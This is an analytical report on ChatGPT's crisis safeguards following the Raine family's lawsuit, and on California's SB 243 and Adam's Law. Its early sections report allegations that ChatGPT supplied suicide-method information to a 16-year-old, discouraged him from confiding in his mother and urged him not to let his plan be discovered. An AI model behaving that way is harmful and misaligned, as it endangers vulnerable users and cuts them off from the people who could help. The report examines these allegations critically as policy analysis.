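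The details of the family's case are allegations from Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. According to the complaint, Adam started confiding in ChatGPT in late 2024. Over the next few months, it gave him information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources, and kept answering when he asked for more. When he wrote that he was going to kill himself, it suggested reaching out for help but continued the conversation. The Raines also allege that it advised him against opening up to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, it allegedly urged him not to let that happen.

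OpenAI's moderation software scored every message for risk. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had stored Adam's age. But OpenAI never stopped a conversation, and his parents learned about the chats only by searching his devices after he died. The software gave a risk score of 0% to a photograph he uploaded shortly before his death. If these figures are right, the software failed to detect the final crisis, but it had worked well enough in the months before to justify doing more than OpenAI did.

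The complaint also says that OpenAI changed its guidelines in May 2024. The old version required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content, while the new one required it to let users feel "heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines allege that OpenAI made the change to keep people chatting. OpenAI may have had a better reason, since ending a conversation abruptly can also hurt someone in crisis. Continuing to talk is defensible if the chatbot withholds dangerous content and keeps steering the user toward outside help, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT did neither.

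The parents want damages and a court order. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* reports that the changes they asked for include age verification for all users, parental controls, quarterly audits by an independent monitor, and a feature that ends conversations when a user mentions suicide or self-harm.

### More than 100 referrals

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in a court filing on November 25, 2025. Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to Carrier Management (2025). They added that Adam had told the chatbot he had repeatedly asked people in his life for help and been ignored. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied causing the death and said Adam had described having had suicidal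 thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters.

*Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) reports that the family's lawyers gave The Washington Post data from Adam's account. The Post counted 74 suicide warnings. OpenAI's figure is higher, possibly because it also includes suggestions to contact trusted people.

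Both counts are consistent with the complaint, which alleges, according to Fortune (2025), that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Even if there were 100 referrals and each answered a different flagged message, 277 flagged messages would have gone without one, although ChatGPT may have written some of those itself.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from excerpts of the chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

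### When the conversation continues

A count of referrals measures how often ChatGPT suggested a helpline, but not what else it said in the same reply or whether it changed its approach after the first ten referrals had achieved nothing. Repeatedly giving a helpline number is a poor safeguard if dangerous information appears next to it.

The number is less impressive if, as OpenAI's defense says, Adam had reported that trusted people were ignoring him. Telling him again to contact trusted people then repeated advice he had already said wasn't working. Using barrier reduction, the chatbot could have asked whom he had told and in what words, then helped him say it more plainly or choose someone else.

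Repeated referral still has some value. In the first Koko trial, many people who had said they were unlikely to use a service later reported using one. But Koko's chatbot responded to people's reasons for refusing, and it could send only what its developers had written.

OpenAI's best argument is that someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years might have died without ever using a chatbot, and no transcript can show what would have happened otherwise. This doubt about causation matters a great deal for liability but less for judging the safeguard, which can be inadequate whether or not its failure caused a death.

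On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. It said ChatGPT might give a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, then break its rules many messages later. The complaint cites OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message and 73.5% when the tests were longer conversations.

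The closest precedent is the case that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Bloomberg Government, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. That case concerned a companion chatbot. The Raine case is a more direct test of helpline referral because OpenAI cites its referrals in its defense.

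### Parental controls and distress alerts

A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI published its plans for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes one change already under way, sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models. OpenAI said these models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

ChatGPT added parental controls at the end of September 2025. When software flags a possible risk of self-harm, specially trained reviewers read the exchange and may alert the parents, according to *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (Jackson, 2025).

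The alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said most parents don't use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find.

The need for a linked account limits the alerts far more than imperfect detection does. Suppose one in ten teenage users has a linked account, and the software and reviewers catch 90% of crises. Then 9 of every 100 teenagers in crisis would set off an alert. Perfect detection would raise that to 10, while linking half of all accounts would raise it to 45.

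An alert can also arrive too late to help. Common Sense Media tested the system in November 2025 by sending messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. The warning took from 24 to more than 48 hours to reach the parent's account, and sometimes it never came. Robbie Torney, who leads the organization's AI assessments, told Engadget that OpenAI might have made a lot of progress since then.

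Another limitation is that ChatGPT alerts a parent or guardian. In the Australian school chatbot that Grové described, the teenager helped choose the contact in advance, so it could be a safe adult outside the home. ChatGPT's design suits families in which the parent can help, but it could make things worse for a teenager whose parent is the danger.

### Age prediction

OpenAI uses an age-prediction system to identify which users should get its protections for teenagers. The system combines the age that users give with signals from their account and behavior. It applies the safer setting when a user's age is uncertain, according to Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens*. Adults who are wrongly identified as teenagers can verify their age to have the restrictions removed, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

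If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager loses the extra protection. An adult mistaken for a teenager gets a restricted chatbot until they prove their age. Choosing the safer setting in doubtful cases means the system misses fewer teenagers but restricts more adults. That's a sensible trade for a safety feature, but nobody outside the company can tell how well the system works. Torney said OpenAI had not published either error rate. He also pointed to press reports that the company had held back erotic features partly because the system was missing too many teenagers.

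Age prediction also can't link a teenager's account to a parent's. It can identify a user as 15 and change how ChatGPT answers, but without a linked account, OpenAI has no parent to notify.

### Helplines on the screen

ChatGPT also shows helplines to users in crisis, whatever their age. OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines in 2025, and by May 2026 ChatGPT offered helplines matched to the user's location. In the United States, a message headed "Help is available" gives the contact details for 988. Matching by location should help avoid the foreign numbers that Pichowicz and colleagues found in many apps. ChatGPT still only refers users to a helpline and does not provide a warm handoff.

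In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time. This at least addresses the right problem, since the warning signs in Adam's case allegedly accumulated over months. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries, which suggests that they don't make ordinary chats worse.

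### The trusted contact

In May 2026 OpenAI extended alerts to adult users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets users aged 18 and over name one other adult for ChatGPT to notify. The contact has a week to accept the invitation, and the feature stays off until they do.

If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, by text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in with the user, but it includes no part of the chat.

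This is a better design than the parental alert in two ways. Users choose who will be told, and they learn that a message may be sent early enough to contact that person first. It would not have helped Adam Raine, because he was 16. Of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey, it would cover only those aged 18 to 21.

The feature works only for people who set it up before they need it. Chatterjee (2026) looked for it that September and warned, in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, that someone in crisis might struggle with the setup. OpenAI's instructions support the warning, since a user has to find the feature in the settings, invite someone and wait for that person to accept. Someone who first tries to set it up during a crisis may have no active contact until the next day.

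The alert feature also requires openness from people who may be hiding how they feel. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman named Rottenberg, whose mother learned about her nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with the chatbot only months after Rottenberg's death. An alert could help in such a case, but only if the person had already agreed to let somebody know. More people might agree if the chatbot offered the feature during an ordinary conversation, well before any crisis.

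### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI combined its protections for minors in a separate version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version automatically applies to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It covers free and paid personal accounts worldwide.

Much of the launch concerned homework, but several changes affect safety:

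- The model follows stricter rules on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content.
- It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.
- Repeated cues identify ChatGPT as AI, and reminders encourage breaks.
- Parents with linked accounts can now receive alerts about eating disorders as well as self-harm.

OpenAI says it aims to reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful content while leaving them able to learn and explore. This is narrower than the title of *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), which suggests that the chatbot avoids the subject of suicide altogether. The difference matters to a 15-year-old who is worried about a friend and needs an answer.

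The default protections are the most valuable because they reach teenagers whose parents have never opened the settings. Adam Raine would probably have been placed in this version, since ChatGPT allegedly had a record of his age. It would have applied stricter rules to his messages, but his parents would have received an alert only if they had linked their accounts to his.

Eating disorders are a reasonable addition to the alerts. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that fewer than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever receiving treatment. She supports the alerts because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents has parents actively help restore the child's weight, but she acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem.

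When Engadget asked for examples of what triggers these alerts, OpenAI said only that any conversation suggesting possible "serious self-harm" could do so. That description may not cover a teenager who is skipping meals and sees nothing wrong with it. The company also did not explain what it would do about a worrying conversation on an account with no linked parent.

### How many users show signs of suicidal intent

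OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people out of 800 million. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would be at least 1.35 million.

The estimate covers all ages and countries, and OpenAI did not publish a figure for teenagers. It also counts only people who showed explicit signs. Teenagers often hint, so it probably misses a larger share of teenagers than of adults. OpenAI's second figure, 0.05%, includes implicit signs, but it is a share of messages and can't be converted into a number of people.

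The 0.15% figure is also sensitive to small errors. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those false alarms would make up two-thirds of the figure. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate and warns that it may change significantly. The company accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss more people in danger. The 1.2 million is best read as a rough indication of scale.

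### Better replies, by OpenAI's own standard

OpenAI also reported that an October 2025 update had improved ChatGPT's replies about suicide and self-harm.

| What OpenAI examined | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | An estimated 65% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines |
| 630 replies in difficult conversations, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired replies |
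| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded by software | The earlier GPT-5 | 91% met the guidelines, up from 77% |

The results are fairly consistent. A rise from 77% to 91% means that failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%. OpenAI had admitted in August that long conversations were a weakness. It also reported more than 95% reliability in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

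The 65% reduction is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If 20% of replies fell short before the update, 7% still did afterwards. If 2% fell short before, 0.7% did afterwards. Among more than a million people a week, the first rate would make failures common and the second fairly rare. The 9% error rate is no substitute for the missing figure because it comes from deliberately hard cases, and OpenAI cautions that such rates don't represent average use.

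OpenAI both wrote the guidelines and measured whether its models followed them. It involved more than 170 clinicians, but when they rated the same replies, they agreed on what counted as a good answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

All three measurements also assess only the chatbot's reply, so they don't show whether anyone contacted the helpline or felt safer the next day. The figures are for models from 2025, and ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 in October 2026. OpenAI has started to include tests with standards for under-18s in its published reports on new models, which is an improvement, but these tests also measure only what the model writes.

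### Can reviewers reach a parent within an hour?

During the August 2026 launch, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before notifying a parent. She said the company aims to do this within an hour of the message.

Golin doubted that OpenAI had hired enough reviewers and wanted to know how many chats they review each day and how long they spend on each one. As a rough estimate, if 1% of the 1.2 million people a week are teenagers with linked accounts, OpenAI would have 12,000 cases to review each week, or about 71 an hour. At ten minutes per case, it would need 12 reviewers on duty day and night. If only 15% of the flags were correct, as for the hypothetical detector in the first section, it would have to review 80,000 cases a week and would need about 80 reviewers on duty.

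A company of OpenAI's size could afford that, so the promise is more believable than Golin suggests, at least while few parents link their accounts. It gets harder to keep as more families link theirs, because each one adds to the queue.

Torney also pointed out that teenagers in the Netherlands or Singapore don't talk about distress the way American teenagers do. A quick review offers little protection if the reviewer misreads the slang, so reviewers need to understand the language and the culture. They also need to know whether a parent, a crisis line or the police would be the right contact in that country.

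The experts who spoke to Engadget agreed that ChatGPT for Teens needs extensive independent testing before anyone recommends it to families. Golin wanted OpenAI to try the alerts with a smaller group first to find out whether they flag the right conversations and lead to "better outcomes overall for the teen". That would have been the right order, because an alert intervenes in a family and can go badly even when it is accurate.

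### More lawsuits and few figures

The Raine case is now one of many. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* that the court had combined a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

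OpenAI has many safety features, several of which respond to requests that the Raines made, but there is little evidence that they help. In its February update, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but did not say how many families use them. Its announcements of the trusted contact and ChatGPT for Teens also give no figures for how many alerts it has sent, how many were false alarms or how many led to a teenager getting care.

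OpenAI could publish the first of those numbers now, because it sends the alerts. It could learn much of the rest by asking parents and teenagers, a few weeks after each alert, what happened and whether the teenager still tells ChatGPT the truth.

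## California's companion chatbot law and the laws that followed

OpenAI largely decides what to publish about ChatGPT's alerts and helpline messages, but California law is starting to limit that. Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report how often they make these referrals, but the reports will not show whether anyone contacted the service.

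New York passed a law with similar provisions earlier in 2025, but SB 243 was the first with protections specifically for young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

### Notices, a crisis protocol and the right to sue

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives operators, the companies that make these chatbots available in California, four main duties toward users.

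| What the operator must provide | Who must get it |
|---|---|
| A clear notice that the chatbot is not human | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was |
| A statement that the user is talking to AI, with a reminder at least every three hours that also suggests a break | Users the operator knows are minors |
| A referral to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line | Any user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
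| A warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users |

A company that advertises AI friends can argue that it doesn't have to give SB 243's general not-human notice, because its customers know they are talking to an AI and nobody is misled. It must still give the notice to users it knows are minors. But SB 243 doesn't require operators to find out anyone's age, so a company that never asks may know of few minors it has to notify.

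The crisis protocol requirement is stricter, because an operator may not let its chatbot talk to users without one. The protocol must aim to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online.

But SB 243 sets no standard for how well crisis detection must work. It doesn't require an operator to check that a helpline is still open, or to do anything more when a user declines to call. It is unclear what counts as "expressing" suicidal thoughts, so an operator could argue that a hint, such as the question about hiding scars in Common Sense Media's 2025 test, doesn't trigger the duty.

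The law requires neither a medical disclaimer nor an adult alert. A chatbot could comply with it and still give a confident wrong answer about a drug interaction.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. According to the California Legislature's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 243*, the trade group TechNet and its allies objected that a glitch in the three-hour reminder could expose a company to lawsuits over trivial violations. The requirement to show an injury should stop many such suits. It will also make serious cases difficult, because a family would have to connect a missing referral to the harm that followed.

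### Which chatbots SB 243 covers

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical help. It also excludes video game bots that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither form relationships nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

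Here is how the definition would probably apply to three chatbots that a teenager might use:

| Chatbot | Covered? | Not-human notice | Helpline protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion app | Yes | For known minors, and for anyone else who could be misled | Required |
| A general assistant that remembers past chats | Probably | The same, if covered | Required, if covered |
| A scripted chatbot that answers teenagers' questions about sexual health | Probably not | Probably not required | Probably not required |

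The companion app is the easy case, since its purpose is to provide a relationship.

The law appears to cover general assistants. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis, *SB 1119*, states that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots" because many such systems use emotional language and can recall earlier conversations. The law firm ZwillGen presumes the definition is meant to cover most general-purpose language models. The exemption for business uses is unlikely to apply, because it covers only bots with no other use, and people also use ChatGPT for many other purposes.

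The law's definition of a companion chatbot still leaves room for doubt. TechNet asked whether a chatbot that conducts a practice job interview is meeting a social need, and whether recalling an earlier question amounts to a relationship. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the definition might cover even ordinary website chatbots. A company that runs a general assistant would be wise to assume the law applies, since a crisis protocol costs far less than arguing about the definition after a death.

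The sexual health chatbot may fall outside the law for two reasons. First, SB 243 defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A chatbot with a fixed menu hardly does this, although one that uses a classifier to interpret questions arguably does. The second and stronger reason is that the law covers chatbots that sustain a relationship with the user. A chatbot that answers a question about contraception and keeps no memory of the user doesn't do this.

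The same chatbot might become a companion chatbot if its developers gave it a name, a personality and a memory, and had it ask how last week's date went, even if clinicians had written every sentence. Because the developers designed it for teenagers, they would also have trouble denying that they knew some users were minors.

SB 243 probably leaves developers of sexual health chatbots free to omit the helpline, which is odd for a safety law because a teenager might well disclose sexual abuse or suicidal thoughts to such a chatbot.

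### What Adam's Law changes in 2027

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it. The law keeps SB 243's crisis protocol, reporting requirements, $1,000 damages and definition of a companion chatbot, but replaces its rules for minors.

Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Apps will largely do this with an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). For websites, California's proposed rules allow methods such as facial analysis or government identification, but not a self-declared age or an age limit in the terms of service. An app like Wysa could no longer rely on being "for adults" if the law covered it. An operator that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of the other new duties.

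According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new notices for children start on July 1, 2027, but the deletion of SB 243's reminders has no delayed date, so it takes effect with the rest of the law on January 1, 2027. For the six months in between, neither law will require break reminders for a user the company knows is 14. Companies can still send them, and the crisis protocol continues throughout.

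News coverage has overstated the duty to alert parents. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law actually gives them a choice. When an operator determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk, it must do at least one of the following:

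- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child in serious danger, and tell the child about it
- give the child a direct way to connect to 988 or an equivalent helpline from the chat or device

A button like Gemini's one-touch panel would probably satisfy the second option, so a company could comply without alerting any parents before a child is hurt. An earlier draft would have made alerts to linked parents the default, with a 12-hour deadline. Giving companies the choice is reasonable because little is known about what happens after an alert, and a company whose crisis detection is too inaccurate for messaging parents can rely on the helpline instead.

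An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot has a separate duty to notify a parent "if practicable". This provision lacks the explicit exception for children whom the message could endanger, although a teenager who survives may live with an abusive parent.

Other parts of Adam's Law address failures that researchers have found in tests. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a safety concern. By January 2028, operators must also run tests with children and parents to see whether they can find and use the safety features. SB 243 requires a notice to be clear and conspicuous but does not require operators to check whether users notice it.

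Unless a parent changes the default time limits, children will get one hour per session and two hours a day. These limits are riskier because the law makes no explicit exception for a child who reaches one during a crisis. Operators will need to plan for this, for example by keeping the helpline on the screen after the chat closes.

Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child, unless its makers designed it for that purpose and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. The law doesn't specify whether the FDA must have cleared the product. Business groups complained, reasonably, that an earlier draft did not separate harmful treatment from ordinary, well-meant conversation. For example, suggesting a breathing exercise to an anxious 15-year-old could count as treatment or as ordinary advice.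 Cautious companies may therefore make their chatbots refuse more health questions.

### Other states, Congress and Europe

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, 12 states had passed companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 require a notice that the chatbot is not human and a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. In October, New York added a second law, which bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

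These are the laws that differ most from SB 243:

| Law | In force | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Now | No extra protections for minors |
| New York, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Bans chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm in conversations with minors, and requires age checks |
| Washington | 2027 | Operators must stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user |
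| Oregon | 2027 | Requires further intervention, based on clinical best practices, if a user remains suicidal after a referral |
| Colorado | 2027 | Requires age estimation and an escalation procedure, and restricts claims to be a health professional |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Bans companion chatbots for minors if they could foreseeably cause certain harms |

Oregon's rule is the most promising of these because it covers what happens after a user ignores the referral. An operator could meet the requirement with barrier reduction, though the law doesn't name a technique. General assistants rarely attempted barrier reduction in the audit by Nepal and colleagues.

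The scripted sexual health chatbot might also need a notice and a crisis protocol in some of these states. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, whether or not they can sustain a relationship. Those laws have exceptions for business uses and narrow functions, so a chatbot that answered only a few set questions might be exempt.

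At least eight states have separate laws on mental health chatbots. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three, and Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. These laws restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals or as able to provide professional care, as some of the chatbots Clark tested did. But a ban on false claims does not require a medical disclaimer, so a chatbot can avoid calling itself a therapist without ever mentioning its limits.

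In August 2026 California lawmakers were considering a similar bill, SB 903, which would ban companies from advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*).

The proposed federal GUARD Act would go much further. Hopelab, a youth mental health organization, describes it as a total ban on AI companions for minors. Newsom vetoed a California bill in 2025 partly because it might have unintentionally had the same effect. A ban would avoid the harms of companion chatbots, but it would also remove whatever support teenagers get from them, and some teenagers would probably lie about their age to get around it.

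The European Union's AI Act also requires a notice that the user is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, but it does not specifically require referrals to a helpline. According to ZwillGen, whether the act applies depends on a system's intended purpose, while SB 243 applies based on what a chatbot can do.

### A minimum standard or an unproven one

Supporters see notices and referrals as the minimum a company should provide. The California State Association of Psychiatrists backed SB 243 because it would produce data on suicidal thoughts among minors and remind users that chatbots are not human, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025). The final law doesn't require those data.

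The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill on free speech grounds. It accepted that the government probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but argued that a company could not tell what would count as an adequate protocol. TechNet argued against Adam's Law in 2026 on different grounds, pointing out that nobody yet had evidence on whether SB 243 was working and that legislators were adding new duties before the first reports were due.

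The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for the bill after amendments in September 2025 removed independent audits and limited the regular reminders to users known to be minors. It warned that the amended bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". That concern is reasonable if parents take a published protocol as proof that a chatbot can recognize a crisis.

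Zuromski and colleagues agree that regulation is largely ahead of the evidence, but they call providing crisis resources a bare minimum. A helpline number might save a life and does little harm if it isn't needed, so it makes sense to require referrals before anyone has proved that they work. The case for repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human is weaker, because most already know they are talking to software. Time limits and parental alerts can do more harm when they go wrong, so legislators should want evidence on them sooner.

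Because SB 243 is vague about the crisis protocol, a company can replace a plain list of helplines with something better without waiting for a new law. Unfortunately, the law gives it no reason to, because a plain referral satisfies the requirement just as well.

### What the 2027 reports will count

From July 1, 2027, each operator must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. The report has to give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports online.

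The reported figure will count referrals but not what happens after them. Two companies could each report 10,000 referrals even if one detected 11,000 crises and 2,000 of the people it referred contacted a helpline, while the other detected 50,000 crises and 100 people contacted a helpline.

The count of referrals doesn't separate users from messages either. The Washington Post counted 74 suicide warnings that ChatGPT gave Adam Raine. If each had included a crisis referral, a report like this would have listed 74 referrals without showing that they all went to one boy. A rising total could mean that more users were in danger, that detection had improved, or that the chatbot was giving the same users more referrals.

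An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to a July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 243* (California Legislature, 2025). Comparing the first figure with the number of referrals would have given a rough idea of how often a detected crisis led to a referral. It would not have shown how many crises the software missed, and neither version required operators to report whether users acted on the referrals.

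SB 243 still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although the final report has no place for the measurement.

The audits under Adam's Law could fill part of the gap. Auditors must describe how the operator tested whether its protections work, which might include data on helpline use, but the public will see only a high-level summary. Existing chatbots don't need an audit until January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

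A more useful report would show how many crises the chatbot detected, how many different users it referred to a helpline, how many of them pressed the helpline button and, from a follow-up survey, how many reached a counselor. California would have to amend SB 243 to collect these figures, because the law limits the report to "only the information listed", but companies could already publish them separately.
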